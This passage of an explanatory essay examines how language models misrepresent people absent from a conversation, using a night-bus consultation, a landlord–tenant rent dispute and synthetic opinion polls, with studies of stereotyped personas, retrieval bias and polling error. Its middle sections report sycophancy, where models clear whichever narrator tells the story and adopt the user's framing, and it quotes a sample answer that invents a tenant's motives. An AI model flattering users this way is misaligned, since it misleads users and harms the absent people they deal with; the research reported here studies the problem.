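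The second remedy, meant to reduce flattening, mostly failed. Wang and colleagues raised GPT-4's *temperature*, the setting that controls how much chance enters into its choice of words, from the default of 1.0 to 1.2 and then 1.4. At 1.4, the model's wording was as varied as people's, but it began to produce nonsense. Its answers were still less varied than people's by the measures based on meaning, which suggests that randomness can produce unusual words without producing the opinions the model has left out.

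If the council only wants a list of points to discuss, it may not need a group label. Wang and colleagues also prompted models with personality types, star signs and random character sketches. On brainstorming tasks, these prompts produced at least as wide a range of answers as prompts based on race, gender or age.

### Do newer models do the same?

Wang and colleagues ran their models in mid-2023, and much better ones have appeared since. They expected the problem to persist in any model trained on unlabelled online text, but made no claim about models trained on text labelled with who wrote it. Later studies have found related faults, although none of those below repeats the full comparison between self-descriptions, imitations and model answers.

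*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) tested five models with many wordings of persona prompts. Results were again worst for non-binary personas, whose self-descriptions varied least and relied most on words that set the group apart, and best for male personas. Hispanic personas replied in a language other than English in up to 10.5% of cases, compared with at most 0.8% for other racial groups. A Hispanic American would have little reason to do this when asked a question in English, which suggests the models were drawing on an outsider's idea of Hispanic Americans.

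*Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closest to Wang and colleagues' contrast. People listed the words they associated with a topic, then the words they thought members of a group would list. The researchers tested how easily a classifier could identify the group, such as Republicans or Democrats, from the words alone. The groups were moderately easier to tell apart when people were guessing about others. GPT-4o mini and Llama exaggerated the differences much further, and changing the temperature didn't make their answers as varied as people's. Neither model is recent, so the study does more to extend Wang and colleagues' finding to another method than to update it for newer models.

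*Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) tested the newest models in these studies by giving partisan personas a briefing and measuring how their attitudes changed. On questions about the opposing party, GPT-5.1's personas moved in the opposite direction from real people, while Gemini's stayed fairly close to the human result. On questions about the personas' own party, Gemini's moved in the wrong direction and GPT-5.1's moved too far. The researchers concluded that both models were relying on stereotypes of hostility to opponents and loyalty to one's own side instead of reasoning from the briefing.

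For the night bus, the result suggests that even a good set of riders' letters in the prompt may not override what the model had already absorbed about bus riders. An official should therefore be able to trace each claim in the answer back to a particular letter.

A model's distorted account of a group can still be more accurate than what the user already believes. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Americans talked to chatbots that represented the other party's views on the environment. Both bots were more extreme than the partisans they represented. But Democrats had underestimated Republicans' support for green products so badly that the Republican bot was still much closer to the truth, and talking to it made their beliefs more accurate. Republicans started out better informed about Democrats and had less to gain. An official who has never met a night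 bus rider may also misjudge riders more than a model does. That would justify using the model to correct the official's first impression, but not treating its answer as the riders' own.

Even attempts to remove stereotypes can rely on outsiders' accounts. In *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a stereotype detector into a system that simulates people with Down syndrome. To learn how stereotypes might appear, they interviewed ten caregivers and health professionals. Caregivers know a lot, but their priorities can differ from those of the people they look after. Wang and colleagues give the example of autism, where relatives have often pressed for medical treatment while autistic people wanted accommodation and less stigma. Wu and colleagues themselves call for methods that involve people with Down syndrome directly.

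### What retrieval leaves out

When a collection is too large to fit in a prompt, a retrieval system has to choose which passages the model reads. Many systems choose with *embeddings*, lists of numbers that summarize a text's meaning, like those Wang and colleagues used. The system computes embeddings for the question and every passage, then picks the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's.

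That choice can favour second-hand text for much the same reason that training does. Suppose the official searches for "what night bus riders want". A columnist's sentence, "night bus riders want reassurance", closely matches the search. A cleaner's email saying "I finish at four and there's nothing else" doesn't mention buses or riders and may not be retrieved. If only two of the 20 passages retrieved are by riders, equal weighting gives 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 90 = 87%, which is even further from the truth than the 84% for the whole file.

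Embeddings can also miss distinctions that matter to people who know the subject. Rystrøm, Burgos-Thorsen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations*, measured this by having experts arrange statements about Danish policy problems on a large canvas. Each expert received 20 statements at a time and put similar ones close together. The researchers then took the statements in threes and recorded which of two statements each expert had placed nearer to the third. They put the same question to 32 embedding models and scored agreement as

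agreement score = 2 × (share of judgments that match) − 1

so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect match scores 1. Two experts who agreed on 90% of judgments would score 0.8. The researchers averaged the scores over easier and harder comparisons. The models agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with one another, by 18 to 27 points on a scale of 100. A second study, on US government uses of AI, found a gap of 16.1 points.

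Models that matched the experts poorly also did worse at sorting the statements into groups, which is how analysts often summarise a large consultation. Opposing statements can contain exactly the same words, as in "keep the bus, scrap the vans" and "keep the vans, scrap the bus". Rystrøm and colleagues warn that if a model puts opposing views in one group, the summary can hide the disagreement.

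Rystrøm and colleagues tested grouping, not retrieval, so the size of the effect on a search is unknown. Their experts, six in each study, were analysts and researchers rather than the people whose problems the statements described. A cleaner might group statements about night buses differently from both the experts and the models.

With 200 texts, the official can avoid the problem by giving the model the whole file. With 200,000 texts, it helps to search riders' texts separately from everyone else's, using phrases a rider might write, such as "my shift ends" or "last bus home". Someone should also read a few randomly chosen passages the search left out.

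### Labelling the file

All of this calls for some clerical work before the model answers anything. Each text needs four labels: who wrote it, how that person is connected to the riders, when they wrote it and what they wanted to achieve. For the night bus, part of the result might look like this:

| Text | Author | Relation to riders | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email: "Keep the bus" | Hospital cleaner | Rider | Last spring, before the telephone booking line | To save the route |
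| 12 identical postcards | 12 people, with wording by the drivers' union | 7 riders, 5 drivers | This month | To save the route and drivers' jobs |
| Newspaper article | Reporter | None, but it quotes two riders | This month | To report a dispute |
| Letter praising the vans | Van company | Would carry the riders | This month | To win the contract |
| Unsigned web comment | Unknown | Unknown | This month | Unknown |

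The labels should come from how a text arrived, such as its sender, its address or the form the writer filled in. Having a model guess the author from the content can be circular. If the model associates objections with riders, it will tend to label objections as riders' texts and then report that most riders' texts are objections.

"Unknown" is a good label for a text whose author can't be identified, and the official can show how much such texts change the result. Of the 40 texts that riders certainly wrote, 24 object, or 60%. If ten unsigned comments also object, including them raises the share to 34 out of 50, or 68%. The official should report both figures.

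You can't tell what someone thinks from a label for their relation or purpose. The UK consultation required respondents to declare any links to the tobacco industry, and 307 did. Of those who answered the question about restricting disposable vapes, 64% supported restrictions, though their links might have suggested they would oppose them. The declarations still allowed the government to summarise these respondents' views separately and then leave them out of its decision. The consultation didn't require respondents to declare links to the vaping industry, so the government couldn't do the same for people with those links.

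The official should not simply delete duplicates. Twelve copies of one postcard contain one set of arguments, so the model should read it only once, but all seven riders who signed it belong in the count of riders who object. Responses from bots should be left out of both the model's reading and the count, though the official should record what was removed and why. A newspaper article should be split, with the two riders' quoted words labelled separately from the reporter's own account. If a councillor repeats the article, the official should treat that as a copy rather than a third source.

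The last job is to list who is missing, by comparing the people who wrote the texts with what the council knows about the bus's riders. Ticket records might show that 300 of the 1,000 riders board at the hospital, while only two of the 40 riders' texts come from there. Records won't show other gaps, such as riders who don't read English or who worry about giving their names to a public body. Stricter identity checks can widen these gaps. Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos, quoted by Bot Mutiny, observed that every barrier against bots also makes it harder for real people to take part. The list should go to the model along with the texts, and to whoever reads the answer. The official can also use it to decide which stops to visit with a questionnaire.

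## When the only account comes from a user with a stake

An official with 200 texts can label them, set some aside and find more riders, but a landlord who wants help with a letter about late rent gives the model only their own account of the tenant. People bring models similar accounts of partners, employees and the other party in a sale.

Suppose the landlord writes that the tenant owes two months' rent, £1,800 in all, has ignored three messages and "obviously thinks I'm a soft touch". The same evening, the tenant asks a model for help too. In the tenant's story, the boiler broke in October, the landlord never returned two calls about it, and the tenant paid a plumber £450. Neither of them is lying, but their accounts barely overlap:

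| Fact | Landlord's account | Tenant's account |
|---|---|---|
| Two months' rent is late | Yes | Yes |
| The tenant ignored three messages | Yes | No |
| The boiler broke and the landlord ignored two calls | No | Yes |
| The tenant paid a plumber £450 | No | Yes |

The landlord's account is selective, and no model can infer that the boiler is broken from a text that doesn't mention it. The landlord may not even know about the plumber. Models also tend to side with whoever they are talking to, even when the facts don't support them. The two problems combine in the remark about a soft touch, which is only the landlord's guess about what the tenant is thinking. If the model agrees with it, the landlord will feel that someone else has confirmed it.

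### The same conflict from each side

Researchers call a model's excessive agreement with its user *sycophancy*. It is easy to detect when the user has a fact wrong, but there is no answer key for whether a tenant is being unreasonable. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) got around this by telling models each story twice, once from each side. They took 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. Readers had cleared the writer in every post. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite each post from the point of view of the other person, who, going by the readers' verdict, should be the one at fault.

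Each model read the two versions separately and had to say whether the narrator was at fault, with no third option. The score is the share of pairs in which the model cleared both narrators:

score = pairs with both narrators cleared ÷ all pairs

The average across 11 models was 48%. In one pair, a mother had told her daughter "you are young and stupid" during an argument about birth control. GPT-4o cleared whichever of them told the story, while Gemini blamed the mother both times.

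Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash did best, at 15% each. GPT-5 scored 22%, GPT-4o 40%, and the seven open-weight models between 49% and 68%. A model that judged each narrator by coin toss would clear both in 25% of pairs. A model that blamed every narrator would score a perfect 0%, so a low score doesn't prove that a model is fair.

A model can also give consistent verdicts and still adopt the user's version of events. When GPT-5 could answer freely, it accepted both narrators' framing of the conflict in 81% of pairs. Framing may matter more to the tenant than verdicts, because a letter about late rent contains no verdict but depends heavily on how the landlord has described the problem.

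A weakness of the test is that GPT-4o often left out details when it changed the narrator. Alexis Wang, in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. Using only the faithful rewrites lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points. If the mother's version had left out the insult, a model that cleared her might have just believed what it read. So the test measures both how selective the accounts are and how far the model takes sides. To separate the two, researchers would have to give a model the same list of facts each time and change only who is asking.

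In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) repeated the test in spring 2026 with newer models and 1,000 of the same pairs. They reached each model through both the interface for software developers and the public website. The table shows how often each model cleared both narrators.

| Model | Developer interface | Public website |
|---|---|---|
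| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

The incomplete rewrites affect these figures too, but they can't explain the gap between the columns, because both columns use the same pairs. Klem and Peters suggest that one possible cause is the instructions companies often add to the models on their websites, partly to make the models warmer. They couldn't test this, and DeepSeek's result is in the opposite direction.

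The landlord would probably use a website, while most researchers test models through the developer interface. Such tests would understate the problem for three of these four models. The models were also not clearly better than those Cheng and colleagues tested in 2025. On the developer interface, the newer Gemini scored slightly better than the old one, and the newer Claude scored slightly worse.

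### What agreement does to the other person

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested whether sycophantic answers influence users, in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes in which Reddit readers had blamed the narrator. They read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done, and then wrote a message to the other person. In the third, 800 participants each talked with a model for eight turns about a real conflict from their own life. Some got a model that tended to agree with them, and the rest got one that didn't.

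| | First imagined study | Second imagined study | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher with agreement | 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower with agreement | 21% lower | 10% lower |

Repair meant things like apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. When writing to the other person, 50% of participants who had received agreement apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

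The study of real conflicts is the best guide to what might happen with the landlord, but it found the smallest effect on repair, about half a point on a seven-point scale. It also measured only what people intended to do, and nobody asked the other people in these conflicts whether they ever got an apology.

The experiments had no neutral condition, so criticism may account for some of the difference by making people more willing to apologise. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often took neutral replies as approval, so a model that drafts the landlord's letter without comment may also seem to approve of it.

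The agreeing replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may partly explain their influence. Participants still rated these replies as better, and often described the agreeing models as "objective" or "fair". In the second study, participants who believed an AI had written the reply trusted it less than those who believed a person had, but its agreement influenced them just as much. So a label reminding the landlord that the advice comes from an AI would probably not protect the tenant.

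### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic trains its Claude models on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long description of how they should behave. It distinguishes *principals*, on whose behalf Claude acts, from other people, whose interests Claude should give weight to. The principals are Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and users. In a negotiation, Claude should be "honest and considerate toward the other party" without representing that party's interests. The constitution also says Claude should avoid sycophancy, mainly for the user's own wellbeing.

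Documents that a user shares count as information. If the landlord pasted in an email from the tenant asking for another month, Claude should not obey the request, but it should take it into account. This would help the tenant, because the email would be the only text Claude has in the tenant's own words.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how it intends its models to behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Care includes "attending to the circumstances of those affected" (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026), and minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of what the model does. But faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, and users direct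 the model's work within limits that OpenAI and developers set. The landlord therefore decides what the letter is for, but the tenant's circumstances should still affect how the model writes it.

Principles like these leave much to judgment when the model has only one side's account. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions of the spec in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Both companies' principles also describe intended behaviour, and the two-sided test shows that models can behave differently.

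"Representing" the tenant can mean arguing for the tenant or describing the tenant. Anthropic tells Claude not to argue for the other side in a negotiation, so a model helping the landlord can ask for the full £1,800 and needn't suggest to the tenant that the plumber's bill might be deducted. But the model can't avoid describing the tenant when it chooses the letter's wording, and it can get that description wrong.

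The model should keep the letter honest and considerate, but this doesn't require it to take the tenant's side. It shouldn't write that the landlord has applied for an eviction order if they haven't, or tell the tenant to leave within a week if the law allows longer. It also has no reason to insult the tenant.

### Two answers to the landlord

Here is an answer that invents the tenant's view:

> Your tenant has stopped replying because they've worked out that you won't act. They know they're in the wrong. A short deadline and a mention of eviction will get their attention.

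The only fact in this account of the tenant's motives is that the tenant hasn't replied. The rest expands on the landlord's remark about a soft touch. A letter based on this account would threaten someone who has spent £450 on the landlord's boiler, and the tenant might respond through a lawyer.

A better answer separates what the landlord has reported from what the tenant might say:

> You've told me that £1,800 is outstanding and that three messages have had no reply. I don't know why the tenant hasn't paid or replied. They might say that they can't pay, that they're holding money back because of a problem with the flat, or that they never saw the messages. Have they asked for any repairs or offered part of the money? If so, I'd like to know before you send this, because it could change how much you ask for.

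The draft could then read:

> My records show that £1,800 in rent is outstanding. Please pay it by 15 December, or contact me by then to agree a plan. If you think the figure is wrong, or there is a problem with the flat that I haven't dealt with, please tell me what happened and send any receipts.

The landlord still gets a firm letter with an amount and a deadline, but the letter now gives the tenant a chance to mention the boiler. The model's three explanations come from what it knows about rent disputes in general, so they help it choose questions but are not evidence about this tenant. It would be just as wrong for the model to announce that the tenant is probably struggling and deserves sympathy. Adding that there are two sides to every story wouldn't help much either, because the landlord can read that and ignore it. The question about repairs is more useful because the answer could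 change the letter.

Users can try to get the better answer by changing the prompt, with mixed results. One common method is to describe the conflict in the third person, as "a landlord and a tenant", so that the prompt doesn't show which of them is asking. When Cheng and colleagues tried this, GPT-4o cleared both narrators in 35% of pairs instead of 40%, and Llama-70B got slightly worse. Asking for two opposite perspectives helped more. On posts where readers had blamed the writer, GPT-4o had accepted the writer's framing 34 percentage points more often than people did, and this method reduced that gap to 16 points. But the model makes up the second perspective, so the landlord should treat it as a list of things to check.

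The landlord can also run a small version of the two-sided test by starting two new conversations with the same facts, asking as the landlord in one and as the tenant in the other. If the model supports whoever is asking, its support is weak evidence that the landlord is right. If it gives the same view both times, the landlord can worry less about bias, but the view could still be wrong because both conversations would leave out the boiler.

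### Whose side should an adviser be on?

The landlord might object that they asked for help and the model acted as a mediator instead. Lawyers and union representatives take their clients' side, and most people think they should. A tenant can get advice too, perhaps from the same model. If every adviser worried about the other side, people who negotiate poorly might do worst, because they need an advocate most.

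This is right about advocacy. Once the landlord has decided to claim the full rent, the model should make that case as well as it honestly can. It shouldn't reveal the landlord's private worries to the tenant or weaken the letter so much that the landlord has to write another. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to respect users' decisions about matters within their own lives, but leave it free to voice concerns.

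But a model can be loyal to the landlord without believing the landlord's theory about the tenant. A good lawyer asks a client what the other side will say, so that the client doesn't hear it for the first time in court. Even a landlord who cares nothing for the tenant needs to know about the boiler before demanding £1,800. The objection also doesn't apply when the user asks for a judgment, such as "Was I unfair to my sister?", because automatic agreement wouldn't help them find out.

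Taking sides is also safer in court, where the other party can have a lawyer and a judge hears both. Outside court, nobody hears the tenant before the landlord sends the letter, and an employee may never see the notes a manager wrote with a model's help. Cheng and colleagues point out that a friend giving advice may consider everyone it affects, partly because friends are accountable to the people around them. A model has no such ties. The more power the user has over the absent person, and the harder it is for that person to reply, the more reason the model has to ask what is missing before it helps.

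Loyalty to the user should count for more when the user is the one at risk. If a user describes a partner who hits them, the model still has only one side of the story, but it doesn't need the partner's version to help the user get to safety. Suggesting that the user ask the partner for it could put the user in danger.

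## Estimating the range of opinion within a group

The landlord's model has to infer what one tenant wants, but the council official needs to know how opinion is divided among 1,000 night bus riders. "Most riders object" is true whether 51% or 99% object. The council might improve the vans and go ahead if 51% object, but it would probably keep the bus if 99% do.

The official can get a percentage from a model in several ways. One is to ask it what share of riders would object. The official can also write 1,000 persona prompts, collect one answer from each simulated rider to form a synthetic sample, and count the objections. Alternatively, each simulated rider can give a probability of objecting, such as 70%, and the official can average these.

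Any of these methods can flatten a group by reporting too little disagreement inside it. A simple measure of disagreement is the chance that two randomly chosen riders give different answers:

chance of disagreement = 2 × share who object × share who don't

This is 48% when 60% of riders object. It falls to 18% if the model reports that 90% object, and to zero if it reports that everyone does. The methods can also misstate the differences between groups, for example by turning a 15-point gap into a 50-point gap or no gap.

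### What training for likelihood rewards

Wang and colleagues found that models' answers varied less than people's, and they attribute this partly to training that rewards likely text. The arithmetic doesn't support the further conclusion that such training teaches a model to give everybody the majority's answer.

In pretraining, the model gives a probability to each possible next word. Its penalty, called *log loss*, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose the next word is a rider's answer, "object" or "content". If a share p of riders object and the model predicts a share q, its average penalty is

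average log loss = −p × ln(q) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)

With p at 60%, different predictions give these results:

| Predicted share who object | Average log loss |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 |
| 60% | 0.673 |
| 75% | 0.727 |
| 90% | 0.984 |
| 99% | 1.848 |

For any p, the penalty is lowest when q equals p, the true split, because the slope of the formula is zero only there. A model that predicts 90% gets a higher penalty because 40% of riders give an answer to which it assigned a probability of only 10%. This kind of training therefore penalizes a model for overstating agreement.

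The loss does reward matching the split in the training text, though, which may differ from the split in the group. If 84% of the texts about riders' views report an objection, as in the council's file, the penalty is lowest when the model predicts 84%. The error then comes from who wrote the texts, and a different loss formula wouldn't fix it.

### Where the disagreement gets lost

A model that has learned the right split of opinion can still produce a synthetic sample with too little disagreement if the official takes the most likely answer from every persona. Suppose the model correctly gives each of 1,000 simulated riders a 60% chance of objecting. The most likely answer for every rider is then "object", so all of the riders in the sample object instead of 60%.

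The same step exaggerates differences between groups. Suppose a neighbouring town has a similar plan and 1,000 riders, of whom 45% object. Taking the most likely answer gives 100% objecting in the first town and 0% in the second, so a gap of 15 points becomes a gap of 100. Someone who checked only the combined total would miss this error, because 52.5% of the 2,000 riders actually object and the synthetic sample shows 50%.

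The remedy is to let the model pick each answer at random according to its probabilities, or to average the probabilities themselves. With random picks, the number of objectors among the 1,000 would usually land within about 15 of 600. At a temperature setting of 1, the model uses its own probabilities, and at 0, it always picks the most likely answer. At 0.5, a 60% chance of "object" becomes 69%, so even a moderately low temperature somewhat reduces the variety of answers.

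Preference training can change the probabilities themselves. After pretraining, developers usually train a model on people's judgments of which of two replies is better. This rewards replies that score well, and it gives the model no reason to match the spread of opinion in a population. In the standard formula, when there are only two possible answers,

new odds = old odds × e^(score gap ÷ β)

where β sets how closely the model must stick to its earlier behaviour. Suppose the old odds of objecting are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and raters prefer replies that object because they are livelier to read. If the score gap is 1.8 times β, the odds rise about sixfold to 9, and 90% of simulated riders now object. The raters don't need to have any opinion about buses.

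Missing information about people causes a different problem. Suppose 81% of the 300 riders who board at the hospital object, and 51% of the other 700, or 60% overall. If the prompts don't mention where anyone boards, the best a model can do is give every simulated rider a 60% chance of objecting. Averaging those chances gives the right total but hides the 30-point gap between the two groups. Taking each rider's most likely answer makes everyone object. More detail in the prompts would help show the gap, but the most likely answers would still be unanimous unless the details revealed which riders were content.

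### Groups too far apart, or too close together

A September 2026 study by Smith and colleagues at Pew compared digital twins with high-quality opinion polls and found especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. The chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* reports that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to portray some answers as nearly universal.

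Such a survey would show too much consensus within each group and too much conflict between groups. Courtney Kennedy, Pew's head of survey methods, had described similar problems in May. *Pew Research warns AI generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026) reports that she pointed to research in which AI polling stereotyped groups, struggled with Republican views and understated disagreement.

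The survey firm Verasight found groups too close together instead. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026), the researchers tried to build the strongest synthetic poll they could. They drew 1,000 adult citizens from US census records, which gave each person's age, sex, race, education, income and location. The records don't include politics, so statistical models built from about 15,000 real survey interviews predicted each person's party, ideology, 2024 vote, news source and view of their own finances. GPT-5.4 then read each profile and gave a probability for every possible answer to 16 political questions. The researchers weighted the simulated people to match the population and added up the probabilities.

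On average, the simulated percentage for an answer was 6.6 points away from the real one. The errors within parties were larger, at 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. Simulated Democrats didn't lean far enough left and simulated Republicans didn't lean far enough right, so both were too close to an even split. Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 only reduced the average error from 6.8 points to 6.7.

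The results of a draft paper by political scientists, *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026), agree with Pew's. (This Kennedy is Ryan Kennedy of Ohio State University.) They gave models the profiles of more than 17,000 people who had taken a large US survey in 2021, and compared the models' answers to 30 policy questions with the people's real answers. They then used the answers to place everybody on a single left–right scale. All but one of the models put the two parties further apart on this scale than the real answers did, and GPT-5 mini nearly doubled the distance.

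The models relied heavily on party when they guessed what somebody thought. Every model's typical error was larger for Republicans than for everyone together, often by a wide margin. The medians across the 30 questions for four of the models were:

| Model | Everyone | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.7 points | 20.0 | 13.6 | 33.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.5 points | 11.7 | 11.2 | 30.0 |
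| Claude 3 Haiku | 8.4 points | 12.4 | 15.7 | 23.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 9.7 points | 10.9 | 20.7 | 19.0 |

Gemini 3 Flash looks like one of the best models in the column for everyone, but it is the worst of the four for Republicans. As with the two towns, combining the groups cancels errors in opposite directions.

### Why the studies may disagree

Verasight sells surveys of a human panel, so it has a commercial reason to find that simulated respondents fail. Pew's surveys also rely on human respondents. These interests are a reason to check both organizations' findings carefully, but they can't explain why one found the simulated groups too far apart and the other found them too close together, since neither error is better than the other for the business of interviewing people. Morris and colleagues also published their prompts and reported where their method did well.

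The format of the answers is a more promising explanation. Shor and colleagues scored one answer per person, and a model that gives the most likely answer for each Republican will make Republicans look more uniform than they are. Verasight's model gave probabilities, which preserve some uncertainty about each person but can also overstate it. If a model rarely goes above 85% for anyone, a party that splits 95 to 5 will come out closer to 85 to 15.

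Verasight also had to guess its simulated people's politics, whereas Shor and colleagues used what respondents reported. Separate models predicted party and past vote, so the profiles may have contained too many unusual combinations, such as Democrats who voted for Trump. Suppose 95% of Democrats who didn't vote for Trump disapprove of him, as do 20% of those who did. If 4% of Democrats voted for him, 92% of the party disapproves. If 20% of the simulated Democrats are Trump voters, simulated disapproval falls to 80%, even if the language model gives the right answer for every profile.

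Verasight's results fit this account, in that the pull towards an even split appeared for parties but not for Black voters, young people or college graduates, who also lean strongly to one side. The census records supplied race, age and education, and only the politics was guessed. Morris and colleagues estimate that the guessing caused about 3.6 points of their 6.6-point error and the language model about 3.0. That division is rough, because they measured the 3.6 points on the predicted traits and got the rest by subtraction.

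Their prompt may have contributed too. In an earlier study, the simulated people had almost never said "don't know", so the researchers specified in the new prompt how common that answer should be, up to 35% on obscure policy questions. This makes the answers look more like a real survey, but that part of the spread came from the researchers' instructions.

A newer model didn't remove the shrinkage. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, published in November 2026, used GPT-6-sol to simulate 1,000 voters in each of 14 states. The simulation usually matched a large voter survey on the direction of the differences between groups but made them too small. It erred most on young voters, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024, the voters about whom party is least informative.

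These studies cannot show how much each cause matters, because they used different people, questions, models and prompts. A better test would give one model the same real profiles and questions twice, asking first for a single answer and then for probabilities. Repeating the test with predicted party labels instead of the real ones would show how much effect the predictions have.

For the night bus, the official should ask the model for probabilities and use each rider's real boarding stop and working hours where the council has them. Even then, the estimated differences between groups could be too large or too small, so the official can't correct them by shrinking or widening them all.

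### Rare groups and reordered facts

Shor and colleagues tested synthetic samples on groups that pollsters struggle to reach, for which people who sell or study such samples sometimes suggest they would be most useful. The test used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now very old. The model put the majority of White Republicans on the correct side of 25 of the 30 issues, but did so for Black Republicans on only 15, the number expected from coin tosses.

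They conclude that models do much worse on rare groups, but their figures don't clearly show this. The model's average error was similar for Black Republicans (27 points) and White Republicans (29 points). If Black Republicans are more evenly divided, an error of the same size will more often make the model predict the wrong majority. The survey also included only 121 Black Republicans, so each question has a margin of error of about 9 points, and the true majority is uncertain wherever opinion is close.

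The comparison among Democrats is stronger evidence because it includes many more people. The average error was 21 points for the 1,682 Black Democrats and 17 for the 4,652 White Democrats. Together with Pew's result for Black adults, this suggests that a model's estimates for a minority group need to be checked separately, even when its estimates for the whole population look accurate.

Shor and colleagues also found that the order of facts in a prompt can change a model's estimate of support for a policy. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the same facts about each of 200 people in 100 random orders, without changing the wording. Depending on the policy, estimated support differed by 6 to 20 points between the lowest and highest runs. For a question about limiting abortion to cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life, it ranged from 21% to 41%.

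Those are the extremes of 100 runs. Most runs were much closer together, with a standard deviation of at most 4 points. Some of the variation may also come from randomness in how the model picks its answers, which the official could check by repeating the survey with the details in a single order. Still, someone who runs a synthetic survey once can't know whether the result is typical. The official could put the riders' details in ten different orders and report the whole range of results. A narrow range would show that the estimate is stable, but not that it is accurate, since a model can make the same error every time.

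Studies that report only overall results miss most of these problems. *Missing the Margins* (Sen, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 211 papers on how well language models represent different groups of people. About 61 of them (29%) reached positive conclusions. Of those, 30% didn't compare several demographic categories or look at the groups within a category. When the positive papers did consider gender or race, 35% didn't specify which genders and 47% didn't specify which races.

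Among the papers that did name their groups, fewer than half included marginalised ones. More than a third of all the papers didn't specify which population their findings applied to, and most of the rest studied only the United States. Sen and colleagues conclude that researchers overestimate how representative the models are. Their review doesn't show that the positive papers are wrong, but the claim that a model matches public opinion may mean only that it matches American opinion in aggregate.

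### Questions that pollsters often ask

Synthetic samples do best on familiar questions that pollsters have asked many times. The average errors in Verasight's strongest synthetic poll varied about sevenfold:

| Question | Average error |
|---|---|
| Which party's candidate for Congress would you vote for? | 1.8 points |
| Do you approve of Trump's performance as president? | 2.1 points |
| Do you approve of the new tariffs? | 5.3 points |
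| Should Washington, DC become a state? | 8.8 points |
| How should Congress balance taxes and social spending? | 11.0 points |
| How much have you heard about the US strike in Venezuela? | 12.8 points |

The errors for the top two questions are close to what a real poll of 1,000 people would produce by chance. People's answers to these questions depend almost entirely on their party, ideology and past vote, and the model was trained on thousands of published polls about both. The strike in Venezuela happened after the model was trained, and a person's party doesn't show how closely they followed the news.

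The firm's first experiment had already shown signs of this pattern. Morris (2025), in *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, built personas from 1,500 real respondents and used GPT-4o mini to predict their answers. The model's estimate of overall Trump approval was only about four points off. But on a new question about relaxing local housebuilding rules, it was wrong about which side was more popular.

When Morris and colleagues added current news to the prompt to help with unfamiliar questions, most answers got worse. The news briefing included an estimate of national opinion, and the simulated people treated the briefing as an instruction about what each of them should think, so their answers converged. An official who gave every simulated rider the same summary of the council's file could make the same mistake. If the summary says that most riders object, the simulated riders may all object, and the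 official will seem to have confirmed the summary.

Good results on familiar questions may also come from a model reproducing polls in its training data, which doesn't show that it can predict new ones. To rule this out, Verasight finalized its simulation's Senate forecasts five weeks before the election. The simulation picked 9 of 14 winners, and polling averages from the same day picked 10. The typical error in the margin between the parties was 8.3 points for the simulation and 6.4 for the polls. The simulation did respectably, but elections suit the method well, and real polls were available for comparison.

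The night bus question is local, no pollster has asked it, and party politics may hardly affect the answers. The nearest evidence is Verasight's test of 52 questions on politics, health, education, technology and other subjects, where the average error was 14.5 points. If the official instead asked 100 randomly chosen riders, and all of them answered, the result would on average be about 4 points from the true 60%. The official could also use those answers to correct the model's estimate.

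## Working from one person's record: predicting, quoting or declining

Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an estimate for a group, but not in a prediction about one person. A doctor trying to work out what an unconscious patient would choose gets little help from knowing that 60% of similar patients choose surgery.

The doctor may have a long record of one person's own words, which the council official mostly lacked. The first question is how much such a record improves a model's guesses.

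### Nineteen studies of people and their twins

The broadest test comes from Columbia University, where Peng and colleagues gave each digital twin one person's answers to more than 500 questions. They then invited the same people back for 19 new studies and had each twin answer the same questions as its human counterpart. The researchers preregistered the studies, publishing their plans before collecting the data. The studies involved 1,784 people and measured 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a certain article or apply for a certain job.

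They scored accuracy as

accuracy = 1 − (average gap between twin and person ÷ width of the scale)

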